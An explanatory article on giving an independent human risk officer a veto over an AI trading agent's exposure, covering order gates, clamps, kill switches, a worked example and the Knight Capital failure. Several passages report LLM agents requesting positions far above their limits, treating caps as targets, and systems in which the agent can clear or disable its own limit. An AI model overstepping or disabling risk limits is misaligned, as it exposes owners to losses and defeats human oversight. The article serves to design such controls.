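# Independent human risk veto over an AI trading agent

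## What a risk veto over a trading agent is

A risk veto over a trading agent is the authority to refuse or reduce the amount of money the agent has at risk, but not to choose its trades. A trading agent is an AI system that repeatedly reads market information, decides on trades and sends or proposes orders, all with little human input. The veto holder sits outside the trading line, which is the people and software that make the trades and are judged on the profit. The veto holder sets a limit on the money at risk, software between the agent and the market enforces it, and the agent continues to research and trade within that limit. Banks and investment firms have long divided authority over human traders in a similar way, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

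### The agent loop

Many recent trading agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of such agents and related tools and describes a common loop. The agent takes in prices, news and company reports, recalls what it stored from earlier decisions, reasons its way to a new decision, turns it into orders, and uses the outcome in its next decision.

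*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates three things in the middle of the loop: the target holdings (what the agent wants to own), the orders it sends, and what it owns once the market has filled them. A fill is a completed trade, and an order can fill in part or not at all. Suppose an agent holds $12,000 of a company's shares and wants $20,000. It orders another $8,000, or 200 shares at $40, but only 150 shares fill. The agent now holds $18,000 of shares, and its next decision has to start from that amount.

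Xia and colleagues warn that research papers often treat an agent's target position as if the market had already delivered it. This matters to anyone limiting risk, because money is at risk through filled orders and orders that may still fill, whatever the agent intended. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires firms that trade by algorithm to count every order against their limits as soon as they send it to a trading venue.

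### Exposure, leverage and drawdown

Exposure is the amount of money that gains or loses value when prices move. An account holding $80,000 of shares has $80,000 of exposure, and a 1% fall in their price costs it $800. An agent may also sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and aiming to buy them back at a lower price. It then loses money if the price rises.

If an account with $100,000 of its owner's money buys $80,000 of shares and sells short $50,000 of others, its gross exposure is $130,000, the value of all the positions added together. Its net exposure is $30,000, the value of the bought positions minus that of the short ones. Its leverage is 1.3, the gross exposure divided by the owner's money.

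Gross and net exposure measure different risks. If every share in the market falls by 1%, this account loses $300, which is 1% of its net exposure. If the agent has chosen badly, and the shares it bought fall by 10% while the shares it sold short rise by 10%, the account loses $13,000, which is 10% of its gross exposure. A ceiling on net exposure alone would let an agent build very large positions on both sides, as long as their dollar values offset each other.

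Options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price, need a different measure. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) calculate the risk for a trader who sells an option that may oblige them to buy 100 shares at $100 each. The trader collects $100 for the option and can lose $9,900 if the shares become worthless. A limit based on the option's sale price would treat this as a small position, so the limit has to apply to the largest possible loss. Some option positions have no maximum loss, and the only useful limit for those is to refuse the trade.

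Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. *Beyond Forecasting*, a 2026 paper on agents that trade contracts on the outcomes of events, defines it in the usual way, as the highest value minus the current value, divided by the highest value. An account that grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and then slips to $102,000 has a drawdown of 15%, even though it is still up $2,000 overall. Risk controls often respond to a drawdown by cutting exposure, which determines how much the account can lose on the next price move. In *Beyond Forecasting*, the software stops the agent from opening new positions once drawdown passes a set threshold.

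### Four ways to intervene

A person can restrain a trading agent by requiring approval of each order, capping the total amount at risk, cutting off all orders, or turning off the model.

| Intervention | What it stops | What keeps running | Positions already open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade approval: a person must accept each order before it goes out | Every order that the person has not accepted | Research, reasoning and proposals | Stay open; a sale also waits for a person |
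| Clamp: an enforced ceiling on exposure, whatever the agent requests | Orders that would take exposure over the ceiling | The whole agent, including trading below the ceiling | Must shrink if they exceed the ceiling |
| Kill switch: a control that cancels open orders and stops new ones | The flow of orders | Research and reasoning | Stay open at full size |
| Shutting down the model | Research, reasoning and new orders | Orders already waiting at an exchange, unless someone cancels them | Stay open, with no agent to manage them |

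Trade approval gives a person the closest view of what the agent is doing but takes the most of their time. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a chat agent can propose orders but can neither place nor approve them. Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems built for options trading and found only three that require a person to approve every order. They also note that approval limits how often an agent acts but not how much one order can lose. It doesn't limit the total loss either, since a person can accept fifty reasonable orders that together make an unreasonable portfolio. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from CFA Institute, the investment professionals' association, sketches such a case, in which no single trade breaches a limit but the portfolio still becomes dangerously concentrated.

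A clamp caps the total amount the agent has at risk. It depends on an order gate, software between the agent and the market that checks every order against limits the agent cannot change. With a ceiling of $100,000 and $95,000 already at risk, the gate allows a $5,000 purchase and blocks an $8,000 one. If the veto holder lowers the ceiling below what the agent already holds, the gate can switch to reduce-only, accepting only orders that lower risk until the positions fit under the new ceiling.

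A European Commission regulation already requires European firms that trade by algorithm to run gates that block orders of unusual value or volume, orders outside a set price range, and orders that could breach the firm's own risk thresholds. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing to make national supervisors more consistent in how they oversee pre-trade controls and governance. The briefing also touches on AI.

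Gates are less common around the new AI agents. Of the 22 systems in Wang and Saxena's sample that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model, and 7 more have a limit that the agent itself can clear or disable. The count of 10 overstates how common these limits are, because 6 of those systems are little-used projects that the researchers picked for the variety of their designs. Among the 15 order-placing systems that brokers offer or that have a following among developers, 4 enforce a limit outside the model. Xia and colleagues report that academic papers often mention exposure checks, drawdown triggers and kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce.

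Placing the limit outside the model matters because an instruction such as "never risk more than $100,000" is only one input to the model's decisions. *Beyond Forecasting* cites earlier findings that such instructions are unreliable when a language model controls the whole process. Its design puts the limits in ordinary code, which also records an auditable reason for each rejected order.

A kill switch is a blunter tool, and narrower than its name suggests. The European regulation requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) confirms that the duty is to pull outstanding orders from trading venues. Cancelling those orders does not sell any shares the firm already holds, so the account in the earlier example would still have $130,000 of gross exposure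 a minute after someone pressed the button. It also could not trade to reduce that exposure until someone restored the flow of orders. Of the 22 order-placing systems in Wang and Saxena's sample, 5 have monitoring with a kill switch that works outside the model.

Shutting down the model can leave an account worse off than a kill switch does. An order waiting at an exchange may still fill after the model stops, and if the agent was balancing one position against another, that balancing stops too. For this reason, the European regulation separately requires a firm to have arrangements for turning an algorithm off and alternative arrangements for managing the orders and positions left behind.

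### Limiting the amount and leaving the trades alone

The clamp is the closest of the four to a pure risk veto. The veto holder decides that the account may have $100,000 at risk instead of $130,000, and the agent decides which positions to cut. Trade approval gives a person a say in every purchase and sale, which makes that person a kind of co-trader. Some automatic rules also determine specific trades. The system in *Beyond Forecasting* caps total exposure, which leaves the choice of trades to the agent, but it also closes any single position that has lost more than a set fraction of its cost.

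The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), guidelines from the body that sets international standards for bank supervision, notes that a chief risk officer who sits on a loan approval committee is in an awkward position when criticising an exposure they approved. Some banks have therefore found it better to give the officer a veto but no power to approve. The same reasoning applies to a trading agent, because someone who helped choose a position has a reason to defend it. The guidelines also allow the risk function, in some cases, to direct a bank to reduce or hedge a risk it already has, so an officer with only a veto need not be passive.

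### Four roles, and what "independent" means

Separation of duties means dividing the work of proposing, limiting, executing and reviewing trades so that no one party controls all of it. According to CFA Institute's post, portfolio managers in a traditional investment firm propose trades, risk teams challenge the exposures, committees approve allocations, and compliance staff review the activity afterwards. With a trading agent, the agent proposes trades, a person outside the trading line sets the limit, and the order gate enforces it under the control of staff who do not run the agent. Somebody else reviews the record, including the orders the gate blocked and every change to the limit.

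Merging any two of these jobs creates a specific weakness. If the agent or its operators can set the limit, they can raise it as soon as it constrains them. If the person who sets the limit also has to enforce it by hand, the limit goes unenforced whenever that person is asleep. A reviewer who also runs the gate has an incentive to overlook its failures. The European regulation separates trading desks from risk control and compliance so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

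Authority over the agent's own code and settings needs the same treatment. According to a CFA Institute post, the hedge fund firm Two Sigma Investments settled charges with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for $90 million in January 2025, after one of its researchers altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The post also describes a slower failure, in which a firm widens its limits to reduce overrides and never tightens them again. Exceptions are a related weak point. Under the regulation, a European firm may send an order that its gate has blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it.

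Independence depends partly on who reports to whom. The European regulation counts a risk control function as independent if it is not subordinate to the trader and can challenge the trader, and it allows an outside company to do the job. The Basel Committee goes further for banks, recommending that the chief risk officer report directly to the board or its risk committee, that only they approve the officer's dismissal, and that the bank publicly disclose a removal.

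A veto holder's independence also depends on how they are paid. The Basel guidelines recommend that banks set the pay of risk staff independently of the business those staff oversee, and that risk managers take no part in generating revenue. A veto holder who receives a share of the agent's profits loses money each time they lower the ceiling in a good year.

The veto holder also needs position data from a source other than the agent. Otherwise, errors in the agent's records will carry over into the limit check. For example, if the agent fails to record a purchase, it will report less exposure than it has, and the gate will let it buy more than it should. European firms must reconcile their own trading logs with data from their brokers and trading venues, in real time where those parties provide real-time data.

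Small organisations cannot always find a different person for each role. The Basel Committee accepts that one person may hold more than one role if this is unavoidable and the roles are compatible, but it advises even smaller banks to have more than one person take key decisions.

### The three lines of defence

Banks organise these roles into three lines of defence. The first line is the business, which takes risks and has to manage them. The second is risk management and compliance, which measure and challenge those risks independently of the business. The third is internal audit, which checks that the other two work.

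An agent and the people who run it belong in the first line, the veto holder in the second, and the reviewer in the third. Under the Basel guidelines, the first line remains responsible for its own risks, and its managers should not rely only on surveillance by the risk function. The agent's operators therefore cannot treat the ceiling as a substitute for sensible position sizes. The guidelines also bar auditors from helping to develop or operate the risk function, so whoever reviews the clamp should not have designed it.

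Giving a person this authority raises two main doubts. People may be too slow to use it, since an agent can make thousands of small decisions while its overseer sleeps. Thomas Ribarits, chief risk officer of the European Investment Fund, says in *AI autonomy may redefine risk management roles* that the industry is "completely underestimating the level of autonomy that AI will soon get". People who do step in may also make results worse, for instance by cutting an agent's exposure after a loss and leaving it too small to profit from the recovery.

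## Worked example: halving an agent's exposure while it keeps running

The account, prices, forecasts and trading volumes in this example are invented. An AI trading agent manages $10m of its owner's money. It decides what to trade every evening, and its orders go to the market the next day. On Monday morning it holds $6m of shares in company A and $4m in company B, and it has sold short $5m of shares in company C. Its gross exposure is $15m and its net exposure is $5m.

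The agent has lost money for two weeks and nobody can yet explain why. The risk officer, who works outside the trading team, has no view on A, B or C. The officer wants to halve the money at risk while staff investigate the losses, so caps gross exposure at $7.5m.

### The scaling formula

The simplest way to fit the positions under the cap is to shrink them all by the same factor:

scaling factor = min(1, cap ÷ gross exposure)

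Here the factor is min(1, 7.5 ÷ 15), which is 0.5.

| | Before | After | Order needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6m bought | $3m bought | Sell $3m |
| B | $4m bought | $2m bought | Sell $2m |
| C | $5m short | $2.5m short | Buy back $2.5m |
| Gross exposure | $15m | $7.5m | |
| Net exposure | $5m | $2.5m | |

Every position halves, so net exposure halves too, and A still makes up 40% of the gross. The "min" stops the formula from enlarging a position. If the agent had only $5m at risk, the cap divided by the gross would be 1.5, and without the "min" the formula would increase every position by half to reach the cap.

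The officer's cap is in dollars, but some systems express such a cap as a share of the account's equity. Agentic Trading's *Risk Controls*, the documentation of a software platform (not the survey with a similar title), defines total exposure as the value of all positions divided by equity, so the officer's cap there would be 75%. The dollar value of a percentage cap changes whenever the account gains or loses money. If equity falls to $9m, a 75% cap drops to $6.75m and forces more sales. If equity grows to $12m, the cap rises to $9m without anyone deciding to raise it. A dollar cap suits a temporary cut better because it stays where the officer set it.

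Mismatched units can also disable a cap. In *AllPath*, one strategy file expressed its position caps as percentages while the system measured positions as decimals. The system was checking whether a position of about 0.2 was below 12, so the cap never took effect. Checking the factor would catch the same mistake here, because the officer expects 0.5 and a factor of 1 means something is wrong with the cap. A missing cap is just as dangerous. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry's trade association, recommends that systems refuse orders in any instrument that has no order size limit.

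### What happens if the officer does something else

If the officer shut down the model or blocked every order instead, all $15m of positions would stay in place. A block would also keep a working agent from protecting the account. For example, if the agent predicted a market fall, it could not sell short $5m of an index fund that tracks the whole market, a hedge that would bring net exposure down to zero. FIA notes that a kill switch can let risk-reducing orders through while stopping those that add risk.

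The officer could also tell the agent to close its short position in C, which looks like an easy way to remove $5m of exposure. The table compares the results if prices move before anyone trades again.

| Action | Gross | Net | Loss if every share falls 10% | Loss if A and B fall 10% and C rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the model, or block every order | $15m | $5m | $0.5m | $1.5m |
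| Close the short position in C | $10m | $10m | $1m | $1m |
| Halve every position | $7.5m | $2.5m | $0.25m | $0.75m |

Of these actions, only halving every position halves the loss in both cases. It also halves the gains. If every share rises by 10%, the account makes $0.25m instead of $0.5m.

### Which orders count as reducing risk

Closing the short position cuts gross exposure from $15m to $10m, so a gate that checked only gross exposure would accept the trade. But the short position was offsetting half of the shares the agent had bought. Without it, net exposure doubles to $10m, and a 10% fall in the market costs twice as much as before.

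The same problem remains once the account is under the cap. The agent could hold $7.5m of A and B and no short position. Its gross exposure would be half what it was on Monday morning, but a 10% market fall would cost $0.75m instead of $0.5m. The officer therefore also caps net exposure at $2.5m, the net exposure of the scaled-down portfolio.

Until the account is under both caps, the gate is in reduce-only mode, and each order has to pass two tests:

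- The order must shrink an existing position without reversing it. Selling $7m of A would fail, because the account holds only $6m and would end up $1m short.
- Once the order fills, net exposure must be within its cap, or closer to the cap than it was before.

A rule that net exposure must never rise would leave the account stuck above its gross exposure cap. Selling $3m of A takes net exposure from $5m to $2m, and selling $2m of B takes it to zero. Gross exposure is then $10m, still $2.5m over the cap. Buying back $2.5m of C would complete the reduction, but a gate enforcing this rule would block the order because it raises net exposure from zero to $2.5m.

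The agent also has to sell A and B before it buys back C. If it tried to buy back $2.5m of C first, the gate would block the trade because net exposure would rise to $7.5m.

AllPath has a simpler rule: its limits on order value never block an order that closes an option position. The reasoning is that a gate that can trap someone in a position is itself a hazard. The rule is safer there than it would be in this account because AllPath's agent can buy options but cannot sell them short. Here, automatically approving every closing order would let the agent close its short position and double its net exposure.

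The two tests also block the index fund hedge, since it opens a new position and takes gross exposure to $20m. The agent can instead bring net exposure to zero by selling $5m of A and B. If those shares trade thinly, the sales could take days, while the hedge might take minutes. The officer might reasonably allow the hedge as a one-off exception until the sales are complete.

### Orders that have not filled yet

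Suppose the reduction is over and the account now has $7m of gross exposure. The agent sends two orders, each to buy $0.4m of shares. Either order alone would take exposure to $7.4m, which is under the cap, but both together would take it to $7.8m, which is over. If the gate counts only filled positions, it will use $7m as the current exposure both times and accept both orders.

To prevent this, the gate has to reserve room for each order as soon as it accepts the order. After accepting the first purchase, it counts $7.4m as committed and has $0.1m left, so it refuses the second. FIA recommends checking current positions and working orders together, even when a working order can't fill immediately.

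American brokers argued over this point when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). One commenter wanted brokers to measure limits on completed trades alone. The SEC required them to count orders as they are entered, because exposure can build up very quickly in electronic markets. It allowed brokers to discount unfilled orders for strategies that complete only a small share of their orders, as long as they keep checking that their estimates are accurate.

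Discounting would be a poor choice for this account. If about half of the agent's orders usually fill, the gate might count each $0.4m purchase as $0.2m. Both orders would pass because the total would come to $7.4m, but the account would reach $7.8m if both filled. A discount makes more sense for a firm that sends thousands of orders and cancels most of them than for an agent that sends a few orders, all meant to fill.

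The gate should count a sale only once it fills, because an unfilled sale has not reduced exposure. If the agent sends a $1m sale and a $1m purchase together, the purchase may fill first and take the account from $7m to $8m. The gate should hold back the part of the purchase that would exceed the limit until enough of the sale has filled. When the agent asks to cancel an order, the gate should also keep that order's room reserved until the exchange confirms the cancellation.

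The gate also needs an accurate record of which orders exist. During AllPath's deployment, the broker returned responses that indicated success but contained no order number, and the system logged them as submitted orders even though the trades never existed. A gate that relied on such a log could treat a sale as under way while the position stayed at full size.

Finally, the cap has to cover the whole account. Agentic Trading's platform checks each agent separately, so two agents that each put 10% of equity into bitcoin will together hold 20%, according to its documentation. If the owner ran two agents, each with its own $7.5m cap, the account's exposure could return to $15m. The SEC describes how a broker can safely divide a limit between exchanges. A broker with a $1m limit for a customer can allow $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it can't use spare room at one exchange to raise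 the limit at another.

### Why the limit is a fixed amount

The officer could have set the gate to multiply every position the agent requests by 0.5. On Monday this would have the same effect as the cap, since the agent requests $15m of positions and would get $7.5m. But if the agent later requests $30m, the multiplier allows $15m, whereas the cap scales the request by min(1, 7.5 ÷ 30), or 0.25, and still allows only $7.5m.

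A multiplier can fail even if the agent never asks for more. As Zhu and Cai describe the trading loop, an agent orders the difference between what it wants and what it has. Suppose the account starts empty, the agent wants $15m of positions, and the gate halves each order:

| Day | Agent orders | Gate allows | Account holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15m | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| 2 | $7.5m | $3.75m | $11.25m |
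| 3 | $3.75m | $1.88m | $13.13m |
| 4 | $1.88m | $0.94m | $14.06m |

After *n* days the account holds $15m × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches the full $15m because the agent keeps ordering the shortfall, without trying to evade the limit. The multiplier would also halve the agent's sales, so it would take longer to get out of a bad position.

Language models sometimes submit requests for positions far above what the risk limits allow. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) tested several models in a simulated trading system with a risk layer that cuts oversized requests. In a test with 51 US stocks, GPT-5.5 requested positions worth 160% of the account's equity in two classes of Google's shares, whose prices move almost identically. The risk layer cut them to 9.5%, whereas a multiplier of 0.5 would have let through 80%.

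The requests also change in size over time. In another of Xue's tests, five models made 52 weekly decisions about a stock index and two cryptocurrencies. After the risk layer cut or blocked a request, GPT-5.5's next request was smaller on average, at 1.14 times the account's equity instead of 1.42. The other four models' requests also shrank, although some of the decline may be ordinary fluctuation, since the risk layer is most likely to step in when a request is unusually large. The risk layer still stepped in at the next decision 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. A limit defined relative to the agent's requests would have moved with each of these changes.

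### How long the reduction takes

Back on Monday morning, the cap immediately stops exposure from growing, but it can't shrink the account until other people buy and sell the shares. Investors trade about $20m of A's shares a day. To avoid pushing the price down, the staff who carry out the sale limit themselves to 10% of that volume, or $2m a day. The time needed is:

days = amount to sell ÷ (daily volume × share of volume)

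Selling $3m therefore takes 3 ÷ (20 × 0.1), or 1.5 days. B and C trade much more heavily, so the staff could finish those orders within hours. But they can't buy back all of C straight away, because net exposure would go over its cap while most of A was still unsold.

| | Monday morning | Monday's close | Tuesday midday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6m bought | $4m bought | $3m bought |
| B | $4m bought | $2m bought | $2m bought |
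| C | $5m short | $3.5m short | $2.5m short |
| Gross exposure | $15m | $9.5m | $7.5m |
| Net exposure | $5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |

If A and B fell by 10% and C rose by 10% after Monday's close, the account would lose $0.95m, compared with $0.75m once the reduction is complete. Delay can cost far more, as the broker Knight Capital found in 2012 when faulty software kept trading.

The staff could sell A faster, finishing in half a day at 30% of daily volume, but they would probably get a worse price. Xue's simulations give some idea of how much execution conditions matter. When Xue made trading slower and more constrained, the share of orders filled fell from 88% to 72%, and the cost of slippage, the gap between expected and actual prices, rose by about 54%. Those figures come from routine trading in three made-up assets, and a forced sale in a falling market could go worse.

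The European Commission regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to adjust their risk limits as liquidity changes. For example, if trading in A dropped to $10m a day, the same sale would take three days.

The officer can plan for this by limiting the size of the position. The staff can sell $2m of A a day, so they can halve the position within one day only if it is $4m or less. The officer sets a $4m limit on A from now on.

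Prices can also push the account over the cap without any trading. If every share rises by 10% after the reduction, gross exposure goes from $7.5m to $8.25m. The gate would miss this if it ran its checks only when an order arrived, so it has to recalculate exposure as prices change and return to reduce-only when the account goes over. An agent can avoid most of these forced sales by staying a little below the cap. At $7m, every share can rise by about 7% before the account reaches the cap.

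### The agent's next decision

On Monday evening the agent reads the news, updates its forecasts and sets its target holdings as usual. It has to start from the $4m of A that the account now holds. If it started from Monday morning's $6m, it could sell shares that are part of its target.

The agent should therefore receive its actual positions from the broker, its unfilled orders, the current caps and the reasons for any refusals. Agentic Trading's platform provides much of this. Its agents see their limits, whether trading is halted, and which rule blocked their last proposal. This helps them choose a suitable size on the first attempt, but the software enforces the limits even if they ignore them.

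The wording of the limit matters because an agent may treat the limit as a target. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded crypto tokens with their users' money. In tests before the launch, agents that read "allocate up to 33%" treated the figure as a target, and some kept trading to stay at it. An agent told that it may hold "up to $7.5m" could also try to use all of it. Barton and colleagues sometimes solved this kind of problem in softer guidance by removing the numbers, but an agent needs to know a hard cap to plan around it. The instructions can at least state that $7.5m is the most the gate will accept and that holding less is fine.

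The position of a sentence can matter too. When Barton and colleagues moved a sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first, the share of agents' recorded reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. They also found that giving agents text from earlier decisions often led to more invented claims, because settings and market conditions had since changed. The agent should therefore get the cap from the gate every evening rather than from its own notes. Otherwise it might keep planning around $7.5m after the officer has raised the limit.

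Xue's experiments suggest that accurate information helps, though unevenly. Each of the five models ran once with true reports of how the risk layer had changed its requests, once with made-up reports and once with none. Towards the end of the 52 weeks, four of the five asked for less exposure with true reports than with none, while Kimi K2.5 asked for slightly more. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for 0.61 times the account's equity instead of 1.01, and GPT-5.5 for 0.90 instead of 0.97. With a single run per condition, the smaller differences could be chance. Xue also found that false reports can make a model too cautious, so the agent should accept information about its limits only from the gate.

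With this information, the agent looks for the best portfolio that fits. Suppose it expects A to rise by 4% over the next month, B to rise by 1% and C to fall by 2%. All three portfolios below have $7.5m of gross exposure and $2.5m of net exposure.

| Portfolio | A | B | C | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by formula | $3m | $2m | $2.5m short | $0.19m |
| Agent's choice within the limit on A | $4m | $1m | $2.5m short | $0.22m |
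| Agent's choice with no limit on A | $5m | none | $2.5m short | $0.25m |

The formula is only a default for when the agent has nothing better to propose, and in this case the agent has a better plan. The account already holds $4m of A at Monday's close, so the agent cancels the rest of that sale. It proposes to sell another $1m of B and buy back $1m of C, both of which trade heavily. The account gets under the cap on Tuesday morning instead of at midday, with a portfolio the agent prefers.

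The agent's forecasts may be wrong, especially after two weeks of losses. Without the limit on A, the agent would put half of the account's equity into the share it ranks highest.

Dollar limits don't account for how much a share's price moves. The agent could replace A with a share that is twice as volatile and stay within every limit set so far. To account for volatility, an example rule from Xia and colleagues caps each position at the smaller of a fixed maximum and a risk budget divided by the risk per unit. If the officer is willing to lose $0.4m on one position on a bad day, and A falls 10% on a bad day, the limit is $4m. For a share that falls 20% on a bad day, it is $2m.

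Once the account is under all its caps, the gate leaves reduce-only mode and the agent can open new positions again. If the agent finds a promising company D, it can buy $1m of D after selling $1m of B. It has to reduce an existing position to make room for each new one, but it can keep researching and trading.

### Lifting the cap

The risk officer who set the cap, or a colleague with the same authority and independence from the trading team, decides when to lift it. The agent and its operators can ask for a higher cap and give reasons, but they can't change the cap themselves. FIA recommends that authorised staff independent of trading manage changes to position limits whenever possible.

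The cap should also stay in place until someone acts. AllPath's automatic control withdraws some of the agent's freedom after a large drawdown and stays on until a person resets it. On Agentic Trading's platform, only the person who deployed the agent can clear a halt caused by losses. The agent can't clear the halt itself, but the decision stays with the trading side, and the deployer may want the agent to start making money again. The platform's emergency switch for all agents expires after 24 hours if nobody clears it sooner. A similar expiry would be a mistake for the officer's cap, since exposure could rise again while the cause of the losses was still unknown.

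Xia and colleagues note that a manual review before trading restarts helps prevent decisions made under stress. The officer can make the review easier by writing down on Monday the conditions for lifting the cap, which here are that staff explain the losses and fix the cause. A shadow book, which tracks the positions the agent would have held without the cap, can provide further evidence.

The following week, staff find that the agent has been receiving out-of-date prices for C. They fix the data feed, and someone outside the trading team confirms that it works. The officer raises the gross cap to $10m and the net cap to $3.3m, and records the time, the reason and the evidence. After two more weeks without a problem, the officer restores the original caps of $15m and $5m.

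Neither change makes the gate buy anything. With $7.5m of positions and a $10m cap, the scaling factor is min(1, 10 ÷ 7.5), which is 1, so the gate leaves the positions unchanged. The agent sees the new cap that evening and decides whether to buy more. If it finds nothing worth buying, its exposure stays at $7.5m.

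## Knight Capital in 2012 and the rules on who controls trading limits

On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital traded out of control for about 45 minutes while senior staff watched the positions grow, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had far less time to act than the officer in the worked example, who had seen two weeks of losses before setting a cap.

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

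### What went wrong

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. From then on, anything that triggered Power Peg would make it send child orders continuously, regardless of how many had already been filled.

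In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It reused the flag (a yes/no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. Starting on 27 July, it installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

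At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, early orders reached the router, and an internal system began emailing staff about the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but 212 customer orders triggered the old code on the eighth. The SEC (2013) said when it announced the settlement that the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill those 212, and that Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

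Knight ended up with long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its gross exposure was therefore about $6.65 billion, but its net exposure was only about $0.35 billion. A limit on net exposure alone would have counted only about 5% of the gross amount. Knight's orders also distorted the prices at which it traded. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

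### The limit that could not stop an order

Many of the unwanted trades went into an internal account used partly for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a gross position limit of $2 million for this account but had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

Knight also lacked a firm-wide exposure limit that would automatically stop new orders. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had not yet filled. Knight had software that shut down trading for certain strategies in one group when losses passed a set amount, but it had not built a similar stop for the router.

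Even a loose limit would have greatly reduced the loss. The positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second, so a gate enforcing the $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. That limit might have been too tight, because the account held positions from several sources and a hard limit could have blocked legitimate trades. But a limit a hundred times higher, $200 million, would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. If Knight had still lost 7% of its gross exposure, as it did in reality, it would have lost about $14 million.

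Knight relied on people watching a screen. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened and sent no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. Heavy trading delayed the tool and made its reports inaccurate. Senior staff noticed the large positions when the market opened, but the account held a mixture of trades, which made it hard to tell where the positions had come from.

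Technology staff then searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made the problem worse, because new customer orders then triggered the old code on those servers too.

The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's staff could disconnect the router without knowing why it was failing. The officer in the worked example could likewise halve the agent's exposure before staff found the out-of-date prices.

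### How much time a person has

A simple calculation shows whether a person can act quickly enough:

loss before control = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce)

When software keeps building up positions, a firm's loss per minute is the growth in exposure per minute multiplied by the share of that exposure the firm eventually loses. At Knight this was $148 million × 7%, or roughly $10 million a minute. This is an average over the 45 minutes, and the loss at any given moment could have been higher or lower. Knight realised the full loss only after it had dealt with the positions.

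| Time until someone stops the orders | Loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.9m |
| 1 minute | $10m |
| 5 minutes | $51m |
| 15 minutes | $153m |
| 45 minutes | $460m |

Dividing the largest loss a firm can accept by the loss rate gives the time it has to respond. At Knight's rate, a firm that could accept a loss of $20 million would have just under two minutes. If its staff needed one minute to notice the problem, three to agree on what to do and one to disconnect the router, the firm would lose about $51 million, so it would need an automatic limit even if its staff were good at their jobs.

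A person has much more time to respond with the account in the worked example. Suppose all $15 million of its positions steadily move 10% in the wrong direction over a trading day of six and a half hours. The account loses about $3,800 a minute, so if an officer takes an hour to respond, it loses $0.23 million, or 2.3% of the owner's money. The owner may not welcome that loss, but can afford it while waiting for a person's judgement.

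Enforcement time includes the time needed to stop new orders and close existing positions. After the last faulty order, Knight still had $6.65 billion of gross exposure, and it would have lost about $66 million for every further 1% that prices moved against its positions.

Some losses happen too fast for anyone to respond. If a company announces bad news overnight and its shares open 30% lower, nobody can sell at the prices in between. The loss is the size of the position multiplied by the fall, so only a limit already in place the day before can reduce it.

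People are best suited to problems that develop over hours or days, such as a strategy that keeps losing money or a portfolio that gradually becomes concentrated in one industry. Runaway loops, duplicate orders, orders with an extra zero and sudden price jumps need automatic limits. A person still makes the important decision in those cases by choosing the limit in advance, when there is time to think.

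Whether people can handle a fault can depend on when they find it. For 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's staff could have used the error emails to find the faulty server before it lost any money. A second technician could have found it even earlier, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the whole incident. Once the market opened, the same fault was too fast for people to handle.

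### The American rule

The law already required Knight to have automatic limits. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, had applied to brokers since July 2011, with some requirements taking effect a few months later. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. It paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

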